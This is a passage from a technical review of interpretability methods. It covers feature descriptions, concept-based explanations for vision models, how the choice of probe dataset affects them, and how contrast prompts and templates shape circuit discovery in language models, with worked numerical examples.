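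5. From each collection, take the ten top passages and five from each quarter of the activation range. Rank the collections separately.
6. Have the explainer label each collection without seeing the other label or the suspected cause. Allow more than one description if the passages fall into distinct groups.
7. Test every description on both collections. Estimate recall from 100 random activating passages and precision from 100 random passages that fit the description. If recall is 30%, a sample of 100 gives a 95% interval of about 21% to 39%.
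8. Write new passages that fit the description, along with close contrasts that don't, and check whether the feature responds as predicted.
9. Steer or ablate the feature in the failing chats before treating it as a cause. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its input.

The investigator can then decide how widely to apply each description:

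| Fits general text | Fits incident transcripts | How to use the description |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | As a label for both, naming the corpora |
| No | Yes | As a label for this product's chats only |
| Yes | No | Not for explaining these failures |
| No | No | Discard it and show a range of activating passages instead |

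## Choosing probe images and concepts for vision models

Many methods for explaining vision models pick from a fixed list of concepts, such as "bed", "lamp" or "striped", whereas Bolukbasi's annotators and Paulo's language models wrote their own descriptions of neurons and features. These methods run the model on a probe dataset, a set of images with concept labels, and look for concepts that match the model's activity or predictions. The investigator chooses both the images and the list, and either choice can change the explanation.

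Suppose a model sorts photos by room and labels some hospital wards as bedrooms. To explain the mistake, the investigator needs to know which features of a photo lead the model to label it a bedroom.

### How the methods compute an explanation

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, label individual neurons. Their probe dataset, Broden, combines several image collections and covers 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. In the networks they studied, a neuron has a grid of activations that covers the whole picture. For each neuron $k$, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across all the images. If $M_k(x)$ is the region of image $x$ where the neuron is above that level and $L_c(x)$ is the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is

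$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The neuron gets the highest-scoring concept as its label, provided the score is above 0.04. If the two regions are equally large, a score of 0.04 means only about 8% of each overlaps with the other. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this threshold surprisingly low, and adds that an overlap does not show that the neuron plays the concept's role in the model. Bau and colleagues found that changing the threshold did not change how networks ranked. This is reassuring for comparing networks, but less so for labeling a single neuron correctly.

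TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced, measures how a concept affects a prediction. The user collects images of a concept, such as stripes, along with some random images. A linear classifier learns to separate the model's activity on the two sets, which gives a direction $v_C$ pointing towards the concept. The sensitivity of class $k$ to the concept on image $x$ is

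$$S_{C,k}(x)=\nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v_C$$

where $f(x)$ is the activity at the chosen layer and $h_k$ converts it into the score for class $k$. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which $S$ is positive.

Any set of images, even a meaningless one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and test whether the score differs consistently from 0.5. But the concept images stay the same, so the test can't show whether other pictures of stripes would have given a different direction. The concept images can also carry associations the user didn't intend. When Kim and colleagues ranked striped images by their similarity to a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes.

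Interpretable basis decomposition, from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, splits up the weights $w_k$ that the final layer uses for class $k$:

$$w_k=s_1q_1+\dots+s_nq_n+r$$

Each $q_i$ is a concept's direction, each $s_i$ is a positive coefficient, and $r$ is the residual that the concepts do not explain. The method repeatedly adds whichever of 660 Broden concepts reduces the residual most. For an image with activity $a$, concept $i$ contributes $s_i\,q_i\cdot a$ to the class score.

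A concept bottleneck model has built-in concepts. It first predicts the concepts, then uses only those predictions to choose a class (*Concept Bottleneck Models*, 2020). *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) writes this as $f(x)=q(h(x))$, where $h$ predicts the concepts and $q$ predicts the class. A user can correct a predicted concept by hand and see whether the class changes.

Some methods convert an ordinary network into a bottleneck model, but an investigator who uses one on a deployed model is then studying a new model, whose mechanism may differ from that of the model that failed. A concept's name also doesn't guarantee that the model uses that concept. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images.

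| Method | What the probe images affect | What the concept list affects |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | The activation threshold and the overlaps | Which labels a neuron can get |
| TCAV | The direction for each concept | Which concepts the user tests |
| Interpretable basis decomposition | The direction for each concept | Which concepts can account for a class, and how much remains unexplained |
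| Concept bottleneck | What the model learns for each concept | What information reaches the final prediction |

### One model explained with two probe datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters. They explained one scene classifier, trained on the large photo collection Places365, once with ADE20K (19,733 images) and once with Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are part of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts.

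Their first method was a simple regression that predicts the model's output from the concepts in each image. These were the most important concepts for four of the scenes:

| Scene | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | Grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | Plaything, road |
| Bedroom | Bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | Bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Cornfield | Field, plant, sky, streetlight | Tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
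| Tree farm | Tree, hedge, land, path, pole | Tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

The model probably does not use dogs to recognise cornfields. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20K's. The two datasets also show the same kind of scene differently. For example, Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons with each dataset. About half of the neurons got very different labels (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). Neuron 384 went from "washer" with ADE20K to "bicycle" with Pascal. The seven neurons labelled "pool table" with ADE20K were labelled "airplane", "ceiling", "horse" (neuron 239), "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "TV monitor" with Pascal. Some of the other changes were harmless, such as "plant" becoming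 "potted plant".

The frequency of a concept in the probe dataset could account for some of these changes. A neuron's active region covers about 0.5% of the probe images by definition. If a concept covers a share $q$ of the same images, then

$$\text{IoU}\le\frac{\min(q,\,0.005)}{\max(q,\,0.005)}$$

Suppose a dog fills 4% of each picture it appears in. Dogs then cover 0.48% of Pascal, and the best possible dog neuron could score 0.96. Dogs cover only 0.02% of ADE20K, so the same neuron could score at most 0.04 there. That is not above the threshold, so the neuron would get another label or none.

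Ramaswamy and colleagues considered whether the neurons respond to several things. They rejected this explanation because only 7 of the 69 neurons scored above 0.04 on both of their labels. That conclusion seems premature, because a neuron that responds to both pool tables and horses would fail this check if one of the datasets contained very few horses.

The dataset's effect is easier to isolate in the TCAV results, because the concept stays the same and only the dataset changes. For each of 32 reasonably common concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues learned one direction from each of two datasets. Both directions were good at finding the concept in their own dataset, with average AUCs of 92.0 and 88.1, where guessing gives 50. But the two directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction. The similarity was 0.27 for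 "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock".

The choice of probe dataset could completely change a TCAV result. Ramaswamy and colleagues took the concept directions from the model's second-to-last layer, where the score for class $k$ is a weighted sum of the activity. The sensitivity is therefore $w_k\cdot v_C$ for every image, so the TCAV score, which is the fraction of class images with positive sensitivity, must be 0 or 1. Because the two datasets gave nearly perpendicular directions for "lamp", moving along the lamp direction could raise the bedroom score for every bedroom image with one dataset and for none with the other.

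Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data and suggest a way to check the resemblance. They retrained the model's last layer to reproduce the model's original predictions on the probe images, using all the activity in the layer below. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. They treat these figures as upper limits on what a concept explanation could achieve with each dataset. ADE20K therefore suits this model better than Pascal does, but still not very well.

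For the bedroom mistakes, the investigator would also want probe images of hospital wards, even if the training data had few of them. Photos of ordinary homes can't show which features the model responds to in both wards and bedrooms.

These experiments tested each method on one model, which is small by current standards. For Network Dissection and the regression, ADE20K and Pascal differ in both their images and their lists of concepts, so the results don't show how much each difference contributed.

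### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining a model's "bathroom" prediction with the concepts "toilet" and "shower" suggests that the model first detects the toilet and the shower, then uses them to recognise the room. This is plausible only if the model can detect toilets fairly easily.

Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each concept from a standard image model's activations. They scored them by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with the concept above images without it, adjusted for how common the concept is. The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for Places365 scenes. For a bird dataset often used with concept bottleneck models, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

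They then looked at ten scenes they had explained with interpretable basis decomposition. Every explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene. For bathrooms, which scored 43.3%, all five top concepts were harder, from toilets at 39.9% down to screen doors at 9.6%.

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that an explanation can be correct only if its concepts are easy to learn. This is a good reason to distrust "screen door", but it is too strict as a general rule, because several unreliable clues can be reliable together. If three independent clues are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Some concepts may also have scored badly because they had few labelled examples. The researchers included any concept with more than ten.

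### How many concepts people can use

Network Dissection can use all of Broden's concepts, but a person has to read the resulting explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online, showed them images, and asked them to mark which concepts were present and guess which of four scenes the model had predicted. Another group saw ten example images for each scene instead of concepts.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example images |
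|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | Not asked |
| Median time per image | 17.4 s | 27.5 s | 46.2 s | 11.6 s |
| Correct guesses of the prediction | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

When asked to weigh simplicity against accuracy, 82% of participants preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend a limit of about 32 concepts per explanation.

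This limit is based mainly on participants' stated preferences. They were already worse at recognizing concepts when shown 16 rather than 8, but their guesses about the model were about equally good at every length. Most participants also knew little about machine learning, and the researchers acknowledge that a developer debugging a model might tolerate a longer explanation. The difference between concepts and example images was too small for this study to distinguish from chance. That is discouraging for concept explanations, because the examples took less time.

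A short list of concepts is easier to read but more likely to leave out the real cause, so it makes sense to search with a long list and shorten the explanation afterwards.

### A bedroom explained without the bed

Suppose the room classifier calls a photo a bedroom whenever it contains a bed and never otherwise. The investigator's concept list includes "lamp" but not "bed". The probe dataset has 1,000 photos, 200 of which contain a bed. Lamps appear in 150 of the photos with a bed and in 80 of the 800 without one.

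| | Photos | Called a bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 230 | 150 (65%) |
| No lamp | 770 | 50 (6%) |

The model classifies all 200 photos with a bed as bedrooms, whether or not they have a lamp, and none of the others. If the list of concepts leaves out "bed", a lamp seems to make the model ten times as likely to predict a bedroom, because photos with a lamp are more likely to have a bed.

A different set of photos would also change the result. If lamps appeared in 600 of the 800 photos without a bed, because many showed living rooms and offices, the model would classify 20% of the photos with a lamp as bedrooms, and 20% of the photos without one. Lamps would then seem to make no difference, even though the model and the concept list were the same.

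A team that believed lamps were causing the model to label hospital wards as bedrooms might retrain it on images of wards and bedrooms with the lamps edited out. The model would probably still call the wards bedrooms, because wards are full of beds.

In interpretable basis decomposition, a large residual can indicate that a concept is missing. Suppose the class weights have length 2 and point exactly along the missing "bed" direction, and the "lamp" direction has a cosine of 0.6 with it. The best coefficient for "lamp" is then 1.2, and the residual has length $\sqrt{2^2-1.2^2}=1.6$, so most of the class is unexplained. But if the cosine were 0.95, the residual would be only about 0.6, and "lamp" would look like a good explanation.

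Residuals can be large in practice. In two of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the residual made up 40% of the score for a living room and 46% for a topiary garden. The concepts "tail" and "sheep" also contributed to the garden's score, perhaps because gardeners often trim hedges into animal shapes.

Network Dissection is less likely to label a bed neuron "lamp", since beds and lamps occupy different parts of the picture. It can still mix up things that overlap. For example, neuron 430 in Ramaswamy and colleagues' model was labelled "bed" with ADE20K and "bedclothes" with Pascal. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer paper on the method, acknowledges that the method's results depend on the vocabulary.

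Gaps in the vocabulary may have affected the original experiments. Bau and colleagues asked people whether Network Dissection's labels fitted the regions that activated each neuron most. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last layer tested, compared with 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer tested, they accepted 37% of the labels and 82% of the descriptions. Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in the first layer to Broden's limited set of colours and textures.

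Leaving "bed" out of a concept bottleneck model's concept set can change the mechanism itself. The model has to predict bedrooms from the concepts it has, so it may learn to rely on lamps. "Lamp" would then correctly explain the bottleneck model but not the original model.

The most direct way to check an explanation is to edit the images. If removing the lamp leaves the prediction unchanged and removing the bed reverses it, the lamp explanation is wrong. Ramaswamy and colleagues similarly suggest generating images with and without a concept, because existing methods can find correlations instead of causes.

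### Noise and tampering in the probe images

Even a well-chosen probe dataset can give unstable neuron labels. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) made tiny changes to the probe images without changing the models. It tested Network Dissection and MILAN, which uses a trained language model to describe the images that activate a neuron most.

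Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, or about 5 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, did not visibly change the probe images. Adding it to every image changed MILAN's descriptions for 28% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, but changed Network Dissection's labels for only 6%. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the figures were 42% and 18%.

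The 28% therefore applies to the more fragile method, and it depends on what counts as a change. Srivastava and colleagues measured similarity automatically and chose the cut-off by judging 500 pairs of descriptions themselves. In a separate test, a change from "plants" to "green grass" scored below the cut-off for similarity, although it would hardly mislead anyone, whereas a change from "birds" to "human faces" certainly would.

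They also designed changes to make the labels wrong. If $t$ is a false concept and $c$ is the neuron's current label, the method looks for a small change $\delta$ to each image that minimises

$$\text{act}_c(x+\delta)-\text{act}_t(x+\delta)$$

where $\text{act}_c$ is the neuron's average activation on the pixels that show concept $c$. This weakens the neuron's response to the real concept and strengthens its response to the false one.

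Altering less than 10% of the probe images, with no pixel changed by more than 4 brightness steps, changed Network Dissection's labels for more than 80% of neurons in the higher layers. In the last layer tested, labels changed for 96% of neurons in the scene classifier and 99% in an object classifier. Giving a neuron a chosen false label was harder. Changes of up to 6 steps achieved this for 57% of neurons in that layer of the scene classifier and 32% in the same layer of the object classifier. In one case, altering 4% of Broden's images changed a neuron's label from "bus" to "bed".

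This kind of corruption requires access to the model and a deliberate search, so it will not happen by accident. It is a risk for outside auditors who use images the developer supplied. Checking the model's accuracy on those images would not reliably expose the tampering, because even the largest change reduced accuracy by less than 2%. To protect themselves, auditors could collect some of their own probe images and compare the labels.

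The random noise is more relevant to an honest investigation. An investigator can add a little noise to the probe images several times and set aside any neuron whose label keeps changing.

### Free-text descriptions and tests on all the images

Newer methods don't need a fixed list of labelled concepts. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares several of them. Describe-and-Dissect uses language models to write a description from the images that activate a neuron most. CLIP-Dissect matches neurons to concepts using a model trained on both images and text. Linear Explanations describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat.

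Earlier human studies mostly showed raters a neuron's top images and asked whether the description fitted, which measures only recall. Oikarinen and colleagues instead measured the correlation between activation and description across the whole probe dataset $D$:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\frac{(a_i-\mu_a)(c_i-\mu_c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$, $c_i$ is the probability that the image fits the description, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations.

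Having people rate every image would cost about $600 for each description of a neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues sampled the most informative images more heavily and weighted the ratings to correct for this, as an investigator can when sampling rare failures from logs. This cut the cost by a factor of about 30. Using Bayes' rule to combine the ratings cut it by another factor of 5.

The second step was needed because raters made errors about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 1% of images, that error rate produces about 15 false reports for every correct one.

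Linear Explanations did best overall on the two vision models tested, ahead of Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA, a language-model agent. More fluent descriptions were therefore not more accurate, at least for these models.

Comparing neurons with random directions can also give a different result when the test covers a whole dataset rather than only the top examples. In the BERT study, the top sentences for random directions were as easy to label as those for neurons. Bau and colleagues randomly rotated a vision layer, which preserves all its information but replaces each neuron with a mixture of neurons. Network Dissection then found 80% fewer distinct concepts. The top examples for a random direction may look alike, but the direction is less likely than a neuron to match a concept everywhere that concept appears.

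Dataset dependence persists in these newer methods because the score still depends on the images. Suppose a neuron is equally active on cats and dogs and inactive on everything else, and its description is "cat". This is its correlation with the description in three possible probe datasets:

| Images with cats | Images with dogs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.67 |
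| 5% | 15% | 0.46 |

The description would seem perfect in a dataset without dogs. A free vocabulary wouldn't help, because no image would suggest the word "dog". MILAN's descriptions, which are also free text, were more sensitive to noise than Network Dissection's fixed labels.

Concept bottleneck models still usually start with a fixed list of concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark for these models, gives the example of predicting melanoma from concepts such as whether a lesion has streaks. If doctors leave a relevant sign off the list, the same problem arises as with the missing bed.

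MAIA can overcome some of the limits of a probe dataset because it can edit and generate images. It could compare a bed without a lamp to a lamp without a bed even if the original images always showed them together, but only if "bed" is among the explanations it tests.

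## Choosing templates and contrast prompts for circuit discovery

To find a circuit, investigators look for the model's own components and the connections between them, so they don't need a list of concepts. They do need prompts, usually many pairs, and how they write the pairs affects which connections end up in the circuit.

### Finding a circuit for subject–verb agreement

Researchers often test circuit searches on subject–verb agreement. After "The book on the table", a model should predict a singular verb such as "is", and after "The books on the table" a plural verb such as "are". Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, search for the connections responsible in roughly this way:

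1. Write a pair of prompts. The *clean prompt*, here "The book on the table", shows the behaviour. The contrast prompt, here "The books on the table", changes the word that should matter and leaves the rest alone.
2. Choose a measure $M$ of the output. For this pair, $M$ is the total probability of singular verbs minus that of plural verbs.
3. Treat the model as a network. Its components are attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and MLPs, which process each position separately. A connection carries the output of one component to a later one.
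4. Score each connection. The exact way is to run the clean prompt, replace what one connection carries with what it carries on the contrast prompt, and record how much $M$ changes.
5. Average each connection's scores over all the pairs and keep the connections with the largest averages, ignoring the sign. Then remove any that no longer lead anywhere.
6. Test the circuit by running the clean prompt again with every connection outside the circuit fixed at its contrast value.

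If $x_1$ is the clean prompt, $x_0$ is the contrast prompt and $M_C$ is the measure when only circuit $C$ can respond to the clean prompt, the faithfulness of the circuit is

$$\Phi=\frac{M_C(x_1)-M(x_0)}{M(x_1)-M(x_0)}$$

Suppose $M$ is 0.6 on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the contrast prompt. The behaviour to explain is the difference, 1.1. If the circuit alone raises $M$ from −0.5 to 0.38, its faithfulness is 0.88/1.1, or 0.8.

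Scoring each connection exactly is slow. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in many of these studies. At two runs per connection for each prompt, 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs. Most researchers therefore estimate all the scores at once from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each connection.

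### The contrast prompt defines what the circuit explains

The contrast prompt affects both the connections' scores and the faithfulness test. If a connection carries the same value on both prompts, swapping in the value from the contrast prompt changes nothing, so the connection scores zero even though the model might need it to do the task.

Contrast prompts can leave out part of a mechanism, as in indirect object identification, another common test task. A typical prompt is "Then, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a book to", and the right answer is "Mary". The contrast prompt replaces the second "John" with a third name, so nothing indicates which of the first two names should come next. Because a name should come next in both prompts, the resulting circuit explains why the model chooses Mary over John but mostly leaves out whatever makes it predict a name at all.

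Researchers create contrasts in different ways. The agreement pair reverses the cue, while the pair with the names removes it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* also tests contrasts made by adding random noise to the model's representation of the words, rather than changing the words themselves. It argues that a connection's importance depends on the combination of clean and contrast prompts and is not a fixed property of the connection.

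In the refund example, suppose a chat contains a vaguely worded tool error and an insistent customer, and the assistant fails only when both are present. The investigator takes the reply up to "Your refund has been" and measures the probability of "confirmed" minus the probability of "declined". On the failing chat, the difference is 0.6.

| Contrast prompt | Measure on the contrast | Difference to explain | What the circuit would probably show |
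|---|---|---|---|
| Same chat with a clearly worded error | −0.7 | 1.3 | How the model processes the tool's reply |
| Same chat with a patient customer | −0.5 | 1.1 | How the model responds to pressure |
| Same chat with a successful refund | 0.9 | −0.3 | Why the model is slightly less sure than after a real refund |

The first two contrasts would probably give different circuits for the same failure, and both circuits could be highly faithful. When the contrast prompt has a patient customer, both prompts contain the vague error, so the components outside the circuit still supply the error's effects when the investigator sets them to their values from the contrast prompt. An investigator who used only that contrast might report that the assistant gives in to pressure and never mention the error message.

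A successful refund is a poor contrast here, even though it seems like the natural comparison, because the assistant says "confirmed" in both chats. The investigator should check that a contrast changes the output before searching for a circuit. It also helps to describe the result narrowly, as the connections that carry the difference between a vague and a clear error message, instead of calling it the false-refund circuit.

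### Measuring how much two circuits overlap

Researchers usually compare circuits with the *Jaccard overlap*, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

In one example, Wu and colleagues compare the circuits for two agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The first circuit has 712 connections, the second has 754, and they share 164. Together they contain 712 + 754 − 164 = 1,302 different connections, so the overlap is 164/1,302, or about 0.126.

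That is low, but two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 17 connections, an overlap of about 0.01. The scale is also strict, since two equally large circuits that share half their connections have an overlap of only 0.33.

Wu and colleagues then tried each circuit on the other prompt. In this test, $M$ is positive when the model favours the verb form that the prompt calls for:

| Prompt | Full model | Its own circuit | The other prompt's circuit |
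|---|---|---|---|
| "The senators like to watch television shows and" | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| "The teachers the parent" | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.22 |

On the first prompt, the borrowed circuit recovered most of the behaviour even though the two circuits had little overlap. Low overlap therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit will fail on another prompt.

The borrowed circuit did much worse on the second prompt, and Wu and colleagues conclude that it pushed the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. They may be right, but their comparison leaves out the full model's value on the contrast prompt, which is where $M$ would stay if the circuit did nothing. If that value was also about −0.22, the borrowed circuit had little or no effect on $M$.

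### Drawing new prompts from the same source

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* redrew its prompts from the same data and found an average overlap of 0.561 between the resulting circuits, which means that two circuits of equal size shared about 72% of their connections. The cut-off in step 5 can cause part of this difference. Suppose 300 connections have large scores, another 400 have nearly identical moderate scores, and the search keeps the top 500. Each search will keep the 300 strong connections and a roughly random 200 of the others. Two searches will then share about 400 of the 600 distinct connections they find, an overlap of 0.67, even though both keep every strong connection.

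An investigator can check for this by repeating the search on redrawn prompts and counting how often each connection appears. In the example, the 300 strong connections would appear every time and the other 400 about half the time. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* uses 100 redraws and recommends that researchers routinely report how stable their results are across them.

The cut-off is only part of the problem, because the scores also vary from prompt to prompt. The study calculated exact scores for the names task in GPT-2 small, and even these varied widely between prompts from the same source. Faster estimates added more variation, so a better estimate can reduce the instability but can't remove it.

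Wu and colleagues found one possible improvement. The usual method, EAP-IG, moves gradually from the contrast prompt to the clean prompt and records the gradient at each of $K$ steps. If $a_k$ is the activity on a connection at step $k$ and $g_k$ is the gradient there, it calculates

$$(a_K-a_0)\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k$$

Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activity during that step:

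$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

A case adapted from their proof shows the difference. Over three steps, the activity on a connection rises by 1/3, then 1, then 1/3, and the gradients are 1, 0 and 1. The output changes by 1/3 + 0 + 1/3 = 2/3, which is also the CEAP score. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient of 2/3 by the total rise of 5/3 and gets 1.11. If a second connection contributes 1, EAP-IG wrongly ranks the first connection above it.

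To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. In models up to Pythia-2.8B, CEAP's circuits generally overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did. They were not consistently more faithful, so CEAP mainly improves stability.

### Rewording the prompts

Rewording the prompts can change a circuit much more than drawing a new sample of them. Wu and colleagues generated agreement prompts from 15 sentence patterns, each with a singular and a plural version. They used CEAP to find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from the different templates. They made the circuits large enough that the average unfaithfulness, $|1-\Phi|$, was less than 0.2.

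In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two clear groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in the other two tasks the researchers tried, though they didn't always form separate groups. In a task about predicting a later year, the circuits mostly changed gradually with the decade in the prompt.

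Their prompts also differed in the position of the noun that controls the verb. In some templates, such as "The book from the authors", that noun comes early, and the model has to carry its number past another noun. In others, such as "The books that the author", it is the last word before the verb. A circuit for the first kind has to move information between positions, which only attention heads can do, while a circuit for the second kind may not need to. The position of the noun might therefore account for part of the split.

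Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the task can appear in countless templates. This is a good reason not to call a circuit found with one template "the agreement circuit". But different templates can produce similar circuits, and the agreement templates in GPT-2 small formed only two main groups. Low overlap between circuits also doesn't show that the model computes the answer in different ways. An investigator would do better to ask how often a new template would produce a circuit unlike any found so far.

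Even when scores are averaged over several templates, the circuit still depends on the mix of templates. Suppose a connection scores 0.9 in one group of templates and 0 in another, and the cut-off is 0.3. If half the prompts come from the first group, the connection averages 0.45 and enters the circuit. If only a tenth do, it averages 0.09 and the search drops it. An investigator who writes nine similar templates and one different one could miss most of the connections that matter in the different one.

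Wu and colleagues also tested whether models trained to have few nonzero weights would use the same circuit for every template. They used two small coding tasks, choosing the right closing quotation mark and choosing between "else" and "elif". With circuits limited to 5.2% of all connections, the average overlap between templates was 0.37 to 0.42 in two ordinary models and 0.21 to 0.45 in ten sparse ones, so sparsity didn't clearly make the circuits more alike. Overlap between templates rose as the number of nonzero weights fell, but overlap between different tasks rose too, which suggests that the models might just be reusing the same parts for more things.

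Random circuits of that size would have an overlap of only about 0.03. The circuits for different templates in these coding tasks therefore overlapped considerably, whereas the two groups in GPT-2 small had near-zero overlap.

### Finding prompt families without contrast prompts

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr et al., 2026) also found prompt families, or groups of prompts with similar circuits. Its method needs no contrast prompts. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards. When an attention head attends to a particular word, the method breaks that attention down into contributions from earlier components. It removes the most influential contributions, one at a time, until the head's attention to the word falls below a threshold. The removed contributions become connections in the circuit, and the method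 then repeats this on the attention heads they came from.

In the task with the names, the prompts fell into different families in different models. GPT-2's circuits depended strongly on the order of the names, so "Mary and John" and "John and Mary" led to different circuits even when John gave the book in both. Pythia's circuits depended on smaller changes in wording. An investigator therefore can't assume that prompt families found in one model apply to another.

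Franco and colleagues also compared the task across four languages. The models reused many of the same components, but the signals passed between them were often language-specific. Comparing only the components would have made these circuits look more alike than they were.

Franco and colleagues used a different method and also found that circuits depend on the template, so the result in Wu and colleagues is unlikely to come only from their choice of contrasts. But an investigator using this method still has to choose which answer to trace back from, for example "confirmed" as opposed to "declined". The method also tests whether each contribution is necessary for a head's attention, not whether it is necessary for the answer. When Franco and colleagues removed sets of these contributions, the model's performance often changed measurably, so the circuits do seem relevant to the task.

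### Changing only the contrast prompts

The contrast test in *CircuitSteer* isolates the effect of the contrasts more directly, because the target prompts stay the same. It uses sparse-autoencoder features from Gemma-2-2B. A connection joins two features in successive layers that are active on the same prompt and have compatible directions. Its score is

$$S=P(\text{connection}\mid\text{target prompts})-P(\text{connection}\mid\text{contrast prompts})$$

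where $P$ is the share of prompts on which the connection appears. The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring connections and averages the directions of their features to get a steering direction for each layer. This table compares each result with the circuit from the original contrasts:

| Behaviour | Contrast prompts | Overlap of connections | Similarity of steering directions | Reduction in the behaviour |
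|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.167 |
| | New draw of the same kind | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.191 |
| | Wikipedia text | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.170 |
| | General web text | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.118 |
| Sycophancy | Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 |
| | New draw of the same kind | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.014 |
| | Wikipedia text | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.000 |
| | General web text | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.000 |

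For toxic text, an overlap of 0.07 means two circuits of 30 connections shared only four. The steering directions were still fairly similar because each is an average over many features, and different sets of features can have similar averages. Any of these contrasts could therefore have been used to reduce toxic text, but each would have led to a very different set of connections.

The sycophancy search failed because the prose contrasts didn't share the target prompts' multiple-choice format. Suppose a connection related to that format appears on every multiple-choice question and never in prose. With prose contrasts, it scores 1. A connection related to agreeing with the user might appear on 60% of the sycophantic prompts and 10% of the prose, and so score 0.5. Format connections could easily fill all 30 places, but with multiple-choice contrasts they would score zero.

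The new draw of sycophancy contrasts is more worrying, because the results changed a lot even though the format matched. Only ten of the 30 connections remained, and sycophancy fell by a fifth as much as before. However, when the researchers randomly redivided the data twice, the reduction averaged 0.073, about the same as with the original contrasts. The new draw may have been unusual, but an investigator with only one set of contrasts couldn't know that.

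*CircuitSteer* bases its search on features that are active together, without intervening to test each connection. These overlaps show how contrasts affect that kind of search, but contrasts may have a different effect on circuits found by patching.

### A faithful circuit from another prompt

Wu and Barez show that searching for a circuit on a single prompt can work badly, which matters to an investigator who may want a circuit for one failing chat. In the task with the names, circuits of 1,000 connections found from single prompts recovered less than half of GPT-2 small's performance on average, while a circuit found from the whole dataset recovered about 65%. They attribute the gap partly to noise in the scores, which averages out over many prompts.

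In one case, Wu and Barez's search on the original prompt found no faithful circuit, but their searches on other prompts found small circuits that worked well on the original. Wu and Barez call these other prompts paraphrases, although for this task the prompts were just different examples from the dataset. For multiple-choice exam questions, the paraphrases were GPT-4o's rewrites of each question.

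One method is to write nine paraphrases of the original prompt, find a circuit from each of the ten prompts, test all ten circuits on the original, and keep the most faithful. On exam questions, circuits chosen this way recovered about 60% of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's behaviour on average with 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the model's total. Circuits found from the original question alone needed about 200,000 connections to do as well.

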